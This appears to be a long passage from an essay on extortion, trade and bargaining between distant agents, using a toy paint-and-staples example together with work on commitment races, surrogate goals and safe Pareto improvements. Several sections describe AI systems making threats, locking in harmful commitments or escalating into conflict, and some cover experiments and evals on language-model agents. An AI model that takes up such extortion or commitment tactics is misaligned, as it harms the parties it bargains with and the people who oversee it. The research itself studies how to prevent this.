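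If actors expect the payer never to pay, the coin-tossing actor tosses its coin and the payer loses 1.5 paperclips on average. If they expect it to pay, it loses the price. So on Christiano's test, the offer is a trade if the price is below 1.5 staples and a threat if it is above. At 0.75 staples, the payer is 0.75 better off than if it had a reputation for refusing. If the actor has switched to always painting and charges the new Nash price of 1.5 staples, the payer does exactly as well as it would have with that reputation. At 2 staples the offer is a threat, even though a payer who already faces an actor that has switched to always painting saves a paperclip by paying.

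The payer also has to be reliable when facing an actor that paints every time a payment fails to arrive. At a price of 0.75, the payer would do better with a reputation for refusing unless it pays more than two-thirds of the time.

Courts face the same problem, because they enforce some agreements made under threat of a lawful act and strike down others. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, argues that such a threat is coercive only if it is contrived, meaning that the act would not have happened if threats had been impossible. If the act would have happened anyway, mentioning it is a warning. Forbidding the warning would lead to the act, and both sides would lose a bargain they preferred to it. Forbidding a contrived threat leaves the victim better off, and the parties could still use a bonus that shared the gain to reach any agreement that raised total value.

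Suppose the actor tosses its coin before it considers any deal. If the coin lands on "paint", an offer to leave the batch plain is an uncontrived warning. If it lands on "plain" and the actor still demands something in return for not painting, the threat is contrived. If the actor hasn't tossed the coin yet, the test has to apply to the risk of painting instead of a definite act. An actor that will honestly follow the toss warns of a 50% chance of painting. An actor that has switched to always painting has raised that chance to 100%, and only the increase is contrived.

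In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling compared a threatened act with what was going to happen just before the threat, while Elhauge compares it with a world where threats are impossible. These baselines can give different answers when the actor committed itself in advance. If it rewrote its code a year ago in the hope of payment, it was already going to paint by the time the payer considered its offer, so the offer looks like a warning on Schelling's baseline. It is contrived on Elhauge's, because the actor would never have rewritten its code if threats were impossible. Elhauge likewise argues that threats people make credible by taking on debts or commitments are still contrived.

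Armstrong remarks that only agents whose utility has a negative side can be extorted. The payer can be extorted because green staples anywhere lower its utility, but the actor only counts staples, so the payer can't threaten it in return. This doesn't settle whether a particular offer is extortion, since the payer can also trade for abstention on fair terms.

Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives fuller conditions for extortion. The extorter must like surrender best. The victim must find both surrender and the threatened act worse than the default. Carrying out the threat must leave the extorter worse off than either dropping it or never making it. Our actor's demand for 2 staples meets all of these conditions except the last, because the actor loses nothing by painting.

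| What the actor does when unpaid | Price | Payer, compared with a reputation for refusing | Contrived? | Meets Armstrong's conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin, as it always would have | 0.75 | 0.75 better off | No | No |
| Always paints, to raise its price | 0.75 | 0.75 better off | Half of the risk | No |
| Always paints, to raise its price | 2 | 0.5 worse off | Half of the risk | All but the extorter's loss |

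The tests give different answers in the second row because only Christiano's depends on the size of the payment. Christiano's test seems more useful to a payer choosing a policy, since it measures how the policy will affect the payer. But to apply it, the payer has to estimate what the actor would have done in a world without payments, which the legal test also requires.

People often disagree about the default even when they can talk. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default, while the Soviets thought any country could station missiles with its allies, as the Americans did in Turkey. *Extortion and trade negotiations* also describes a photographer who sells an adulterous couple his pictures of them. If he went looking for them, this is blackmail. If they merely wandered into his shot, he may be charging a fee to suppress the pictures.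 But he may never look for couples and still be there only because photographers who work elsewhere go out of business.

Indifferent actors might end up the same way. If those that happen to paint when unpaid earn more staples and build more agents like themselves, most surviving actors will paint when unpaid, even though none of them planned a threat. Armstrong also says in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* that extortion and a trade offer differ little apart from the default.

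### Why an FDT agent refuses threats

An FDT agent refuses threats for much the same reason that it leaves the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an actor would lose 0.2 staples by painting, perhaps because the paint uses up metal. It would not otherwise paint, but it could threaten to do so unless the payer makes it 1 staple. A payer that only compares paying with refusing once it has been threatened will give up 1 paperclip to save 3. An actor that can predict this will make the threat.

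The FDT payer treats the actor's prediction as depending on the payer's own decision. If the payer's policy is to refuse, an actor that predicts this can only lose 0.2 staples by making the threat and carrying it out. So the actor makes no threat, and the payer loses nothing.

A payer with a policy of refusing loses 3 paperclips when the actor fails to predict the refusal and threatens anyway. If a payer who gives in would always face a demand for 1 staple, refusing is the better policy as long as fewer than a third of such actors threaten a payer who refuses. A causal decision theorist will say that a payer already facing the threat should pay, just as Schwarz says that an agent who can see the million should take both boxes.

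An agent that refuses threats can still trade for abstention with an actor that really would have painted. *Planecrash*, a story Yudkowsky wrote with other authors, includes gods who know this decision theory. They won't bargain with anyone who threatens to destroy the world for leverage, but they will bargain with someone who honestly prefers its destruction to leaving things as they are, and they have ways of checking. One god would like such a person to succeed but has to avoid helping him too much, because if the other gods concluded that he was merely that god's instrument, they would treat his demands as a threat and refuse.

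An indifferent actor could build a successor that values green at a hundredth of a staple, so that the successor would genuinely prefer painting. To refuse this threat, the payer has to consider why the successor likes green as well as whether it does.

Refusal also works less well against the indifferent actor itself. The actor that wasted metal had a reason to avoid threatening a payer who would refuse. The indifferent actor gets nothing from such a payer whether or not it paints, so refusal removes the reward for threatening but adds no penalty.

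### Giving in some of the time

Flat refusal is also wasteful when two well-meaning agents disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky proposed giving in with a probability just low enough to make the demand unprofitable, an approach Mikhail Samin later explained on LessWrong.

Two people have $10 to divide. One proposes a division, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the fair split is $5 each, but the proposer demands $9. The responder accepts with a probability just under 5/9, so the proposer expects slightly less than $9 × 5/9 = $5 and would have done better to propose the fair split. If the proposer demands $6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The responder expects about $0.56 from the first offer and $3.33 from the second, but would get nothing from either by rejecting every unfair offer.

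Samin applies the rule to Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In his version, a driver who keeps going gets 5 if the other swerves, a crash gives both −100, and the fair payoff is 2. If one driver has committed to keep going, the other can swerve about 97% of the time and the committed driver will still expect no more than the fair payoff. The probability can be this high because a crash is so bad for the committed driver.

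The indifferent actor has no crash to fear. Let t be the payment that a threatener demands, q the probability that the target pays, and k what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat. The threatener expects

qt − (1 − q)k.

If the threatener would get nothing without threatening, it expects to lose by threatening when q is below k/(t + k). For a demand of 1 staple, the limits are as follows.

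| Loss from carrying out the threat (k) | Payer must give in less often than |
|---|---|
| 1 staple | 50% |
| 0.2 staples | 17% |
| 0.01 staples | 1% |
| Nothing | No probability is low enough |

When the actor loses nothing by carrying out its threat (k is zero), any chance that the payer gives in (q above zero) makes the threat profitable. If q is also zero, the actor gets the same whether it threatens or not, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties. The problem is worse in acausal trade, because an actor's policy applies to every payer it might face. An actor that loses 0.2 staples by painting needs more than one payer in six to give in to a demand for 1 staple. An indifferent actor profits even if only one in a million gives in, and it carries out the threat against the other 999,999 by painting their staples green.

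The payer is in a better position when it can also withhold a fair deal. For an actor with a true default of one half, we can take the fair price to be the Nash price of 0.75 staples. If the actor demands 1.5, the payer can accept with a probability just under one half, so the actor expects slightly less than 0.75. If it demands 3, the probability has to be under one quarter. The prospect of losing the fair price then deters the actor, in place of the loss that usually deters a threatener. If the actor demands 1.5 anyway, the payer expects to lose about 2.25 paperclips, three times what it would have lost under the fair deal. If the actor would never have painted, the fair price is zero and the payer has nothing to withhold.

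All of this requires the payer to know a lot about the actor. If a target knows nothing about a threatener's payoffs, Samin advises it not to give in at all. One critic objected that anyone would swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards their car, so agents have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replied that an LDT agent swerves for natural boulders but not for boulders that somebody made because they expected drivers to swerve.

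An indifferent actor that breaks ties arbitrarily is very like a natural boulder. If it paints only because painting came first on its list of options, nobody arranged this to extract a payment. But another actor with the same goals and code might have put painting first in the hope of payment, and a distant payer can tell the two apart only by guessing at their history. The rule also has no rigorous basis yet. When the critic asked for a version of LDT from which these results follow mathematically, a participant recalled Yudkowsky describing that as an open problem.

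### When neither side adapts to the other

The argument for refusing threats assumes that the threatener predicts the target's policy and adapts to it. DiGiovanni considers this assumption too convenient in the 2023 post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. A target that refuses threats has deliberately made its policy independent of the threatener's so that nobody can exploit it. By the same reasoning, the threatener may make its demand unconditional because it expects many targets to comply with a demand they cannot change.

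Updatelessness doesn't solve this problem, because two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are again playing Chicken. In the paint example, the actor can hold out for 1.5 staples or be flexible, and the payer can hold out for 0.75 or be flexible. Suppose they settle halfway, at 1.125 staples, if both are flexible.

| | Payer holds out for 0.75 | Payer is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Actor holds out for 1.5 | Actor 0, payer −3 | Actor 1.5, payer −1.5 |
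| Actor is flexible | Actor 0.75, payer −0.75 | Actor 1.125, payer −1.125 |

The actor does better by holding out if it thinks the payer is more than two-thirds likely to be flexible. The payer should hold out only if it thinks the actor is more than 80% likely to be flexible, because the payer has much more to lose from a clash. Each decides from its own starting beliefs, which may not agree. If both are confident that the other will be flexible, both hold out, and the batch is green.

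DiGiovanni doubts that capable agents will all reason their way to the same fair policy, as a defender of LDT might argue. Two agents can share an ideal decision theory but still differ in how they model the problem, which evidence they notice and what shortcuts they take. There is also no single most effective way to bargain, since what works depends on whom an agent expects to meet. He doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because more agents will accept symmetric divisions, but he thinks some agents may find such demands worth the risk.

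Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what happens when agents anticipate this. He calls agents that choose only by expected consequences both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone likely to give in and give in to anyone who has already committed. Each agent therefore wants to commit first. In Chicken, for example, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, unless both do it at once.

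An agent commits "first" if it does so before learning about the other's commitment, whatever the clock time, so the problem can arise between agents that never meet. An agent that reasons about a distant partner for too long may discover that the partner has committed to a harsh demand, and if it is a coward, it will comply. So it has a reason to commit early, when it has thought less and understands less. Kokotajlo suggests that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once.

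In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two AI systems resolve to punish bullying. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into war. In the earlier case where the payer had metal for only 2 staples, those two solutions gave prices of 1.5 and 1.2. An actor that treats 1.2 as an insult and a payer that treats 1.5 as extortion could both be trying to resist bullies. Kokotajlo wasn't certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on them.

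*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, originally argued that an agent can easily resist such influence by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and then claimed only that the proposed procedure could stop a slight overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

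Yudkowsky earlier proposed a way to limit the damage when two sides disagree about what is fair. Each side starts from the outcome it thinks fair and lists outcomes that are progressively less fair to itself and also slightly worse for the other side, such as payoffs of (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98). If the lists meet, both sides avoid a fight, and neither has gained by exaggerating its idea of fairness. DiGiovanni grants that the method has these advantages once both sides have agreed to use it. But an aggressive agent would decline to take part if it expected its opponent to back down without the method and feared that a guarantee against the worst outcome would make the opponent bolder.

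### Bargaining rules that ignore threats

Another approach is to choose a bargaining rule that threats can't influence. The Nash solution isn't one, since it rewards our actor for throwing away its coin. The ROSE value, which came out of discussions on LessWrong, is an attempt at such a rule. It is related to the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint gain. The Shapley value gives each member of a group the average of what that member would add, taken over all the orders in which the members could join. The ROSE value drops one of the Shapley value's conditions, that the order of the players must not matter in the smaller games within the larger one.

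A threat-resistant rule has to distinguish what an agent would do because it wants to from what it would do to gain leverage. This is easy if the agent has even a slight preference, because that preference determines what it would do if offered nothing in return.

An exactly indifferent actor values painting and not painting equally in themselves. The threat-resistant rule then needs a further convention about ties, which can set the amount given for abstaining anywhere from zero to 1.5 staples. The rule alone therefore doesn't settle that amount in the one case where the actor was supposed to abstain for almost nothing.

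Both agents would also have to use the same rule. The Shapley value is the only solution that meets its list of conditions, but an agent can reject one of those conditions without being incoherent or exposing itself to a series of bets it is sure to lose. An agent that prefers Nash's solution can reasonably keep asking for 1.5 staples.

### Giving threats a harmless target

Surrogate goals are meant to make threats harmless without changing the threatener's chances of getting what it demands. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post, and Yudkowsky had a similar idea independently.

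*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. Alice might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless the agent withdraws from the local market. Bob therefore makes his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

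The payer could try this by starting to object to blue staples, which it has never minded, as much as it objects to green ones. An actor that wanted leverage could then threaten to paint its batch blue. If the deal failed, there would be some blue staples and no more green ones than before.

Surrogate goals normally require a substitute threat by which the threatener would lose as much as by the original one. An indifferent actor meets this condition, since it loses nothing by using either colour, but it has no reason to prefer blue. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the target could give in slightly less often to threats against its original goal. With an indifferent actor, the smallest difference should be enough. If the payer offers 1.5 staples to prevent blue and 1.49 to prevent green, the actor will threaten to use blue.

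The surrogate goal does not prevent the green batches that a coin-tossing actor would paint anyway. It might also make the payer spend staples to prevent blue batches that nobody meant as a threat.

Credibility is the greater difficulty between distant agents. Alice has to believe that Bob's agent really cares about burnt money, but a distant actor knows the payer only statistically, and the payer can't announce that it has started to mind blue. The actor will keep threatening to use green unless payers commonly adopt a surrogate goal and actors can work out which one. Working that out is hard because blue is no more obvious a choice than purple.

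Surrogate goals have an advantage over paying potential threateners not to make threats. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, such a payment has to be based on what the other side would otherwise have done. Bob can adopt a surrogate goal without knowing whether Alice was likely to threaten him.

Their paper also tested whether language models could respond to the substitute threats as they would to ordinary ones. It used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas. A simple prompt worked badly. Fine-tuning the model on its own answers to ordinary threats worked much better, as did using three separate prompts to detect a substitute threat, translate it into the ordinary one and respond to the translation.

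The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the fine-tuned models. The models were fairly old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-3.5 often refused to translate the threats. The experiments measured only whether the target treats both threats alike. Oesterheld and colleagues leave it to later work to measure how much other agents could extract with each kind of threat.

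### Improvements that leave the contest unchanged

A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, no matter how they would have bargained before. They don't have to agree on what is fair or on who would have won.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the idea with a game of Chicken. If both players dare, they crash and get −9 each. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each. One of the players can also concede, which gives the other 8 and itself 0. It would never concede on its own, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff.

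The players agree in advance to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper instead of acting, and to let the papers determine what they do. They can now combine the third option with payments. If one writes "dare" and the other writes "swerve", the one who wrote "swerve" concedes, or the two use an equivalent arrangement, and the winner hands over 3 of the 8, leaving them with 5 and 3. By choosing suitable actions and payments for the other results, they turn every old payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. Two players who write "dare" get −2 each instead of −9, and two who write "swerve" get 4 each instead of 3.

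The new game only rescales each player's payoffs, so it has the same strategic structure as the old one. If people play games with the same structure in the same way, and never choose an option that is always worse than another, both players should prefer the new game, even if each expects to win.

Payments alone can't produce this kind of improvement in the contest between the actor and the payer. In three of its four outcomes the batch is plain, and the payer gives up one paperclip for each staple the actor gets. Nothing is wasted in those outcomes, so no change can make one agent better off without making the other worse off, and their payoffs have to stay as they are. But a rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, including those from the clash. A symmetric version of Chicken in the same paper has the same problem.

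Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by having the two agents sell a security to an outsider beforehand and share the proceeds. If both agents then held out, the actor would leave the batch plain after all, and the payer would give the 3 paperclips it had saved to the security's holder. Both agents would end up as they would have after a clash, so neither would have a reason to bargain differently. A buyer who thought a clash 10% likely would value the security at 0.3 paperclips. This works for players who can sign contracts, provided that the sale doesn't influence how they bargain, but not for the actor and the payer, because neither ever learns what the other did and so nobody could determine whether the holder was owed the paperclips.

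The paper also tested several methods on random two-player games with three to nine options per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Safe improvements were more frequent and larger than under earlier methods when players could destroy some of their own gains, and especially when they could pay each other. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, because they let the players redistribute the gains. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, found efficient methods for identifying safe improvements under some kinds of commitment, but showed that the problem is NP-hard under others, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

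Agents may also rule out these improvements before anyone proposes them. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them might lock in commitments incompatible with a later agreement, or weaken the other side's reasons to accept one. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a plan for testing models for such behaviour.

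Distant agents face this risk and can't discuss it. A payer that has committed never to reward a threat of any kind can't use a surrogate goal, because an actor that predicts the refusal gains nothing by switching from green to blue. If the actor is indifferent, it can also stay with green at no loss.

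## What happens when other agents also care about the action

So far, only the payer has cared what colour the staples are. Suppose a third agent, the rival buyer, wants the batch green. It values thumbtacks, and a green batch is worth 2 extra thumbtacks to it. The payer still counts a green batch as a loss of 3 paperclips, and the actor is still indifferent and would paint the batch green half the time if nobody paid it. Each agent can make one of another agent's items by giving up one of its own, so we can compare their gains directly.

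If nobody bids, the payer expects −1.5 and the rival +1. Now suppose the actor lets the higher bidder choose the finish, in return for as many staples as the loser bid. The payer bids up to 3 staples and the rival up to 2, so the payer wins, makes 2 staples and gets a plain batch. The payer ends up with −2, the rival with 0 and the actor with +2. Both bidders would have done better if the actor had never offered the choice, and the actor gains only because they disagree.

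They bid this much because each fears that the other will win. Certain abstention was worth only 1.5 staples to the payer when there was no rival and the alternative was a coin toss, but now the alternative to winning is a batch that is certainly green. In *Strategic Nonparticipation*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) study sales that harm the bidders who lose. They point out that nobody in such a sale has a fixed maximum price, because what a bidder will pay depends on who it thinks will win otherwise.

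The rival also raises the lowest price an indifferent actor can accept. With one payer, that price was close to zero, and the Nash price was 0.75 staples. Now the actor gives up the rival's 2 staples whenever it leaves the batch plain, so it bargains exactly like an actor that likes green by 2 staples. It doesn't have to threaten to paint the batch, because if the payer doesn't trade, it will paint it for the rival's staples.

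All this assumes that the losing bidder keeps what it offered. Distant bidders never learn who won, so each decides whether to make its staples by predicting the winner. If the payer and the rival both expect to win by making 2 staples, the actor gets 4 staples and one of the bidders gets nothing in return.

### What economists know about bidding for an action

*Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) analyses contests of this kind, with examples ranging from construction contracts to bribes for officials. Each bidder names a payment for every action the decision-maker might take. The decision-maker then picks the action that leaves it best off, and each bidder pays what it offered for that action. The bidders know one another's preferences.

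Even so, the result can be wasteful. In their opening example, two bidders compete for an object that the seller can split into two pieces. Bidder A values the first piece at 6, the second at 5, and the whole at 8. Bidder B values the first piece at 5, the second at 6, and the whole at 7. Giving each bidder its favourite piece would create 12 units of value. But if each expects the other to bid only for the whole, neither gains by bidding for a piece, so A buys the whole object for 7, and the sale creates only 8 units of value.

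Bernheim and Whinston focus on offers they call truthful. A truthful bidder's offers for two actions differ by exactly as much as the actions differ in value to it, except that no offer can fall below zero. A bidder never loses by restricting itself to truthful offers, whatever the others do. When all bidders make truthful offers, the decision-maker chooses the action with the highest total value.

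They also give a formula for the results when there are two bidders and an indifferent decision-maker. Each bidder gets the highest total value that any action gives the two of them, minus the most that any action gives the other bidder. In the paint example, a plain batch gives the highest total, 0. The payer therefore gets 0 − 2 = −2, and the rival gets 0 − 0 = 0. The actor gets 2 staples, as in the auction above.

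The rival would still lose if green were worth 2.5 thumbtacks to it, though the payer would then give 2.5 staples instead of 2. Being good at making what the actor wants can help the rival. Suppose it could make two staples for each thumbtack it gave up. It could then bid up to 4 staples and would win at the payer's limit of 3, giving up 1.5 thumbtacks for a gain worth 2. The batch would be green even though the payer dislikes green more than the rival likes it.

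The bidders may also overlook a compromise. Suppose the actor could paint the batch blue, which the payer doesn't mind and which is worth 1.5 to the rival.

| | Finish | Payer | Rival | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody bids for blue | Plain | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Truthful offers on all three finishes | Blue | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

The first row is stable because getting blue would take 2 staples, which is more than blue is worth to the rival and no better than plain for the payer. In the second row, the payer offers 0.5 for plain or blue, and the rival offers 0.5 for green. This fits Bernheim and Whinston's general finding that the decision-maker earns more when the bidders' interests conflict more. An actor that wants staples therefore has no reason to draw attention to blue.

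There is less reason to expect truthful offers between distant agents. Bernheim and Whinston give two reasons to expect such offers. The offers are simple enough for bidders to settle on without talking, and the outcomes are the only ones that survive if groups of bidders can talk and rearrange their bids. Only the first reason applies to distant bidders, because they can't talk, and they would also have to think of the same list of colours.

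### A truce between the bidders

The payer and the rival could both avoid the auction's losses by agreeing not to compete. The payer makes 1.25 thumbtacks for the rival, and the rival doesn't bid. The payer then gives the actor a token amount, say a hundredth of a staple, to leave the batch plain.

| | Payer | Rival | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays and the actor tosses a coin | −1.5 | +1 | 0 |
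| The actor sells to the higher bidder | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| The bidders make a truce | −1.25 | +1.25 | A token |

A plain batch is worth 0.5 more to the two bidders together than a coin toss, and the truce splits this equally.

To reach the truce without communicating, each bidder has to work out that the other exists, how much it cares about green, and what the actor would do unpaid. They also have to choose the same disagreement point, which is what happens if the truce fails. The figure of 1.25 uses the coin toss. If the bidders use the auction instead, a truce saves them 2 staples between them, and splitting that saving equally means the payer makes only 1 thumbtack. If the payer reasons this way and its rival expects 1.25, each will think it has kept the truce until the rival predicts a shortfall and bids.

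The payer and the rival each also have an incentive to cheat. If the payer makes the thumbtacks but bids only a token amount, the rival can take them, outbid the payer and end up with about 3.25, leaving the payer with −4.25. If the rival stays out, the payer can make no thumbtacks and still buy a plain batch for almost nothing.

Suppose each agent matches the other's choice with the same probability, and that the ordinary auction follows if both cheat. The rival should then keep the truce if this probability is above about 72%, and the payer should if it is above 85%. The payer can make the truce safer by leaving its full bid of 3 in place, since it pays only what the loser bids. The rival then gains nothing by bidding, so it should keep the truce at any probability above 50%. The payer's threshold falls only to about 81%.

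Pairs that include the actor can break the truce too. The actor and the rival could paint the batch and share a gain of 2, whereas the truce gives them only 1.25 and a token. The payer and the actor could make a deal without the rival, in which the payer gives the actor 1 staple instead of making 1.25 thumbtacks. Neither pair can improve on the auction this way, because the auction already gives the actor and the rival 2 between them, and the payer and the actor 0. So, without enforcement, bargaining among the three tends to move them back towards the auction.

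Jehiel and Moldovanu found even more instability in their model, where the owner of a good may sell it to one of several competitors. If the competitors pay the owner not to sell, they can do better by paying one another smaller amounts not to buy. If they pay one another, one of the payers can do better by paying the owner slightly less instead. Every agreement breaks down in a similar way unless, at a minimum, one buyer values the good at twice the total harm its purchase does to the others.

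Ukraine's nuclear disarmament resembles the paint example. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil, and several countries were interested in buying weapons or fissile material. The United States and Russia didn't want the weapons but feared who else might get them, and both gave Ukraine large sums as it disarmed. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, used the case to work out how a seller can earn the most from such fears. All the bidders would be better off if they all stayed away from the sale, but if the others stay away, each one gains by taking part. The economists also found it hard to imagine a credible agreement in which the United States paid potential buyers not to buy.

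These arguments assume that bidders take one another's choices as given. If the payer and the rival can treat their choices as depending on each other, a truce can hold for the same reason that Clippy and Stapley cooperate. They may be better placed than most traders, since both face the same question of whether to bid. But the actor's choice may also depend on theirs, and the actor wants them to bid against each other. Barasz and colleagues left games with more than two players as an open problem. They found it easier to imagine two programs cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma than three agreeing on how to divide a prize that they lose if no majority agrees.

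### Patrons

The agent that benefits from an action need not be the one that rewards it. TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, is better understood as DefectBot's patron than as a mere troublemaker. DefectBot never cooperates, so other agents have no reason of their own to cooperate with it. TrollBot gives them one by rewarding those who do.

With the payoffs used earlier, a patron can give up less than its beneficiary gains. If TrollBot cooperates with a program that defects against it, TrollBot gets 0 instead of 1. If that program then cooperates with DefectBot, DefectBot gets 4 instead of 1. A patron that cares about DefectBot's payoff as much as its own would think this worthwhile.

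TrollBot's incentive conflicts with PrudentBot's, because PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that defect against DefectBot. A program that defects against DefectBot can get 3 from PrudentBot but only 1 from TrollBot. A program that provably cooperates with DefectBot gets 1 from PrudentBot and 4 from TrollBot, because TrollBot doesn't check how the program treats TrollBot itself. If the program never meets DefectBot, being provably willing to cooperate with it gives a higher average payoff when TrollBots are more than two-thirds as common as PrudentBots.

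TrollBot was an example of why no policy does best against every possible partner. Barasz and colleagues proved the stronger result that whenever two programs of the type they study behave differently against at least one other, some third program of that type cooperates with the first and defects against the second. A trader can therefore only look for a policy that does well against the partners it thinks are common.

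Barasz and colleagues didn't expect anyone to meet a naturally occurring TrollBot. This is reasonable if programs multiply according to their own payoffs, since a program that gives things away to benefit a stranger should die out. But among agents with every kind of terminal value, some may care how third parties are treated, and an agent that rewards distant traders for how they treat others doesn't have to compete with those traders.

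Patronage can also reverse the result of the auction. Suppose a fourth agent doesn't care about paint but wants the rival to get its way, and values this at 1.5 staples. Together, the rival and its patron can bid 3.5 staples for green, more than the payer's limit of 3. If the payer has modelled only agents that care about colour, it will offer 2 staples and wrongly expect a plain batch.

### When several payers share the harm

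The payer may have allies too. Suppose two payers would each lose 3 paperclips from a green batch, while the rival still bids 2 staples. Each payer would rather give 2 staples alone than let the rival win, but would prefer that the other give them. Jehiel and Moldovanu describe two firms with the same problem. A new technology is useful only to a third firm, and either of the two would buy the patent just to stop that firm from getting it. Each hopes the other will buy it, so if the third firm values the patent less than its use would cost either of them, they won't both enter the auction.

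A firm can stay out by missing a deadline or declining to pay a deposit. A distant agent can stay out even more easily, by never working out what the actor would accept, which leaves its ally to provide the staples. If both agents do this, the batch is green and each loses 3. If each instead gives 2 staples with probability 1/3, neither can do better by changing its own probability, but the batch is still green with probability 4/9.

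Perfectly correlated payers will not each rely on the other to pay. If both pay the full price of 2 staples, each ends up at −2, which is better than −3 but wastes 2 staples. If each pays half, each ends up at −1. But they need to know how many payers there are to work out the right share. If two payers think there are three, each will offer two-thirds of a staple, and their total of 1.33 will lose to the rival's offer of 2.

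Bernheim and Whinston showed that even uncorrelated bidders don't necessarily free-ride. Suppose three payers would each lose 1 paperclip. With truthful offers, they together match the rival's 2 staples and the batch stays plain. But they can divide the 2 staples in any way that has none of them giving more than 1, so each would like the others to give 1 and itself nothing. It is also stable for nobody to give anything, since one payer acting alone would have to give 2 staples to save 1 paperclip.

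Free-riding becomes harder to avoid when the agents making offers don't know exactly what the actor wants. *Menu Auctions under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Stole, 2025) extends the theory to this case. Each agent lowers its offer a little, hoping that the actor will accept less, and ignores the harm to the other agents if the actor refuses. Martimort and Stole call the result a tragedy of the commons. A very large number of agents making offers may have no influence at all, even if together they care a great deal.

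A simple calculation without the rival shows how correlation changes this. It assumes that the actor's liking for green is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3 staples. The payers lose 3 paperclips in total from a green batch, split equally, and each chooses how much to offer for a plain one. The responsiveness in the table is how much each payer expects every other payer's offer to rise when its own rises by 1.

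| Number of payers | Chance of a plain batch at responsiveness 0 | At 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 29% | 40% | 50% |
| 10 | 9% | 16% | 35% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 33% | 50% |

When the agents offering staples are uncorrelated, they lose nearly all their influence as their number grows. With a responsiveness of r, the chance of a plain batch never falls below r/(1 + r), no matter how many agents there are. Perfect correlation brings that chance back only to 50%, because the agents then act like a single agent that would rather risk a refusal than offer the full 3 staples.

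Correlation is more plausible among payers than between a payer and an actor, because payers who share a harm face the same choice for the same reason. Hofstadter's argument about shared answers fits this case well, but it is weaker when the payers differ in wealth or in how much they lose. They could then all follow the rule "whoever loses most should pay", and none would pay if each believed that someone else loses more.

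The actor could also end the free-riding itself. In Jehiel and colleagues' scheme, the seller charges each party almost as much as it would lose from the sale it fears most, and makes that sale if the party refuses to pay. With the two payers who each lose 3 paperclips, the actor would make a green batch unless both pay. Neither can then rely on the other to pay, so the actor collects almost 6 staples instead of 2, though much of that is extortion by the earlier tests.

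Correlation can also help the payers' rival. If the rival were a crowd of agents that each liked green a little, free-riding could keep their combined bid near zero, and the payers could buy a plain batch for a token amount. But if the crowd's choices were closely correlated, it could bid the full 2 staples, and the payers would have to match that.
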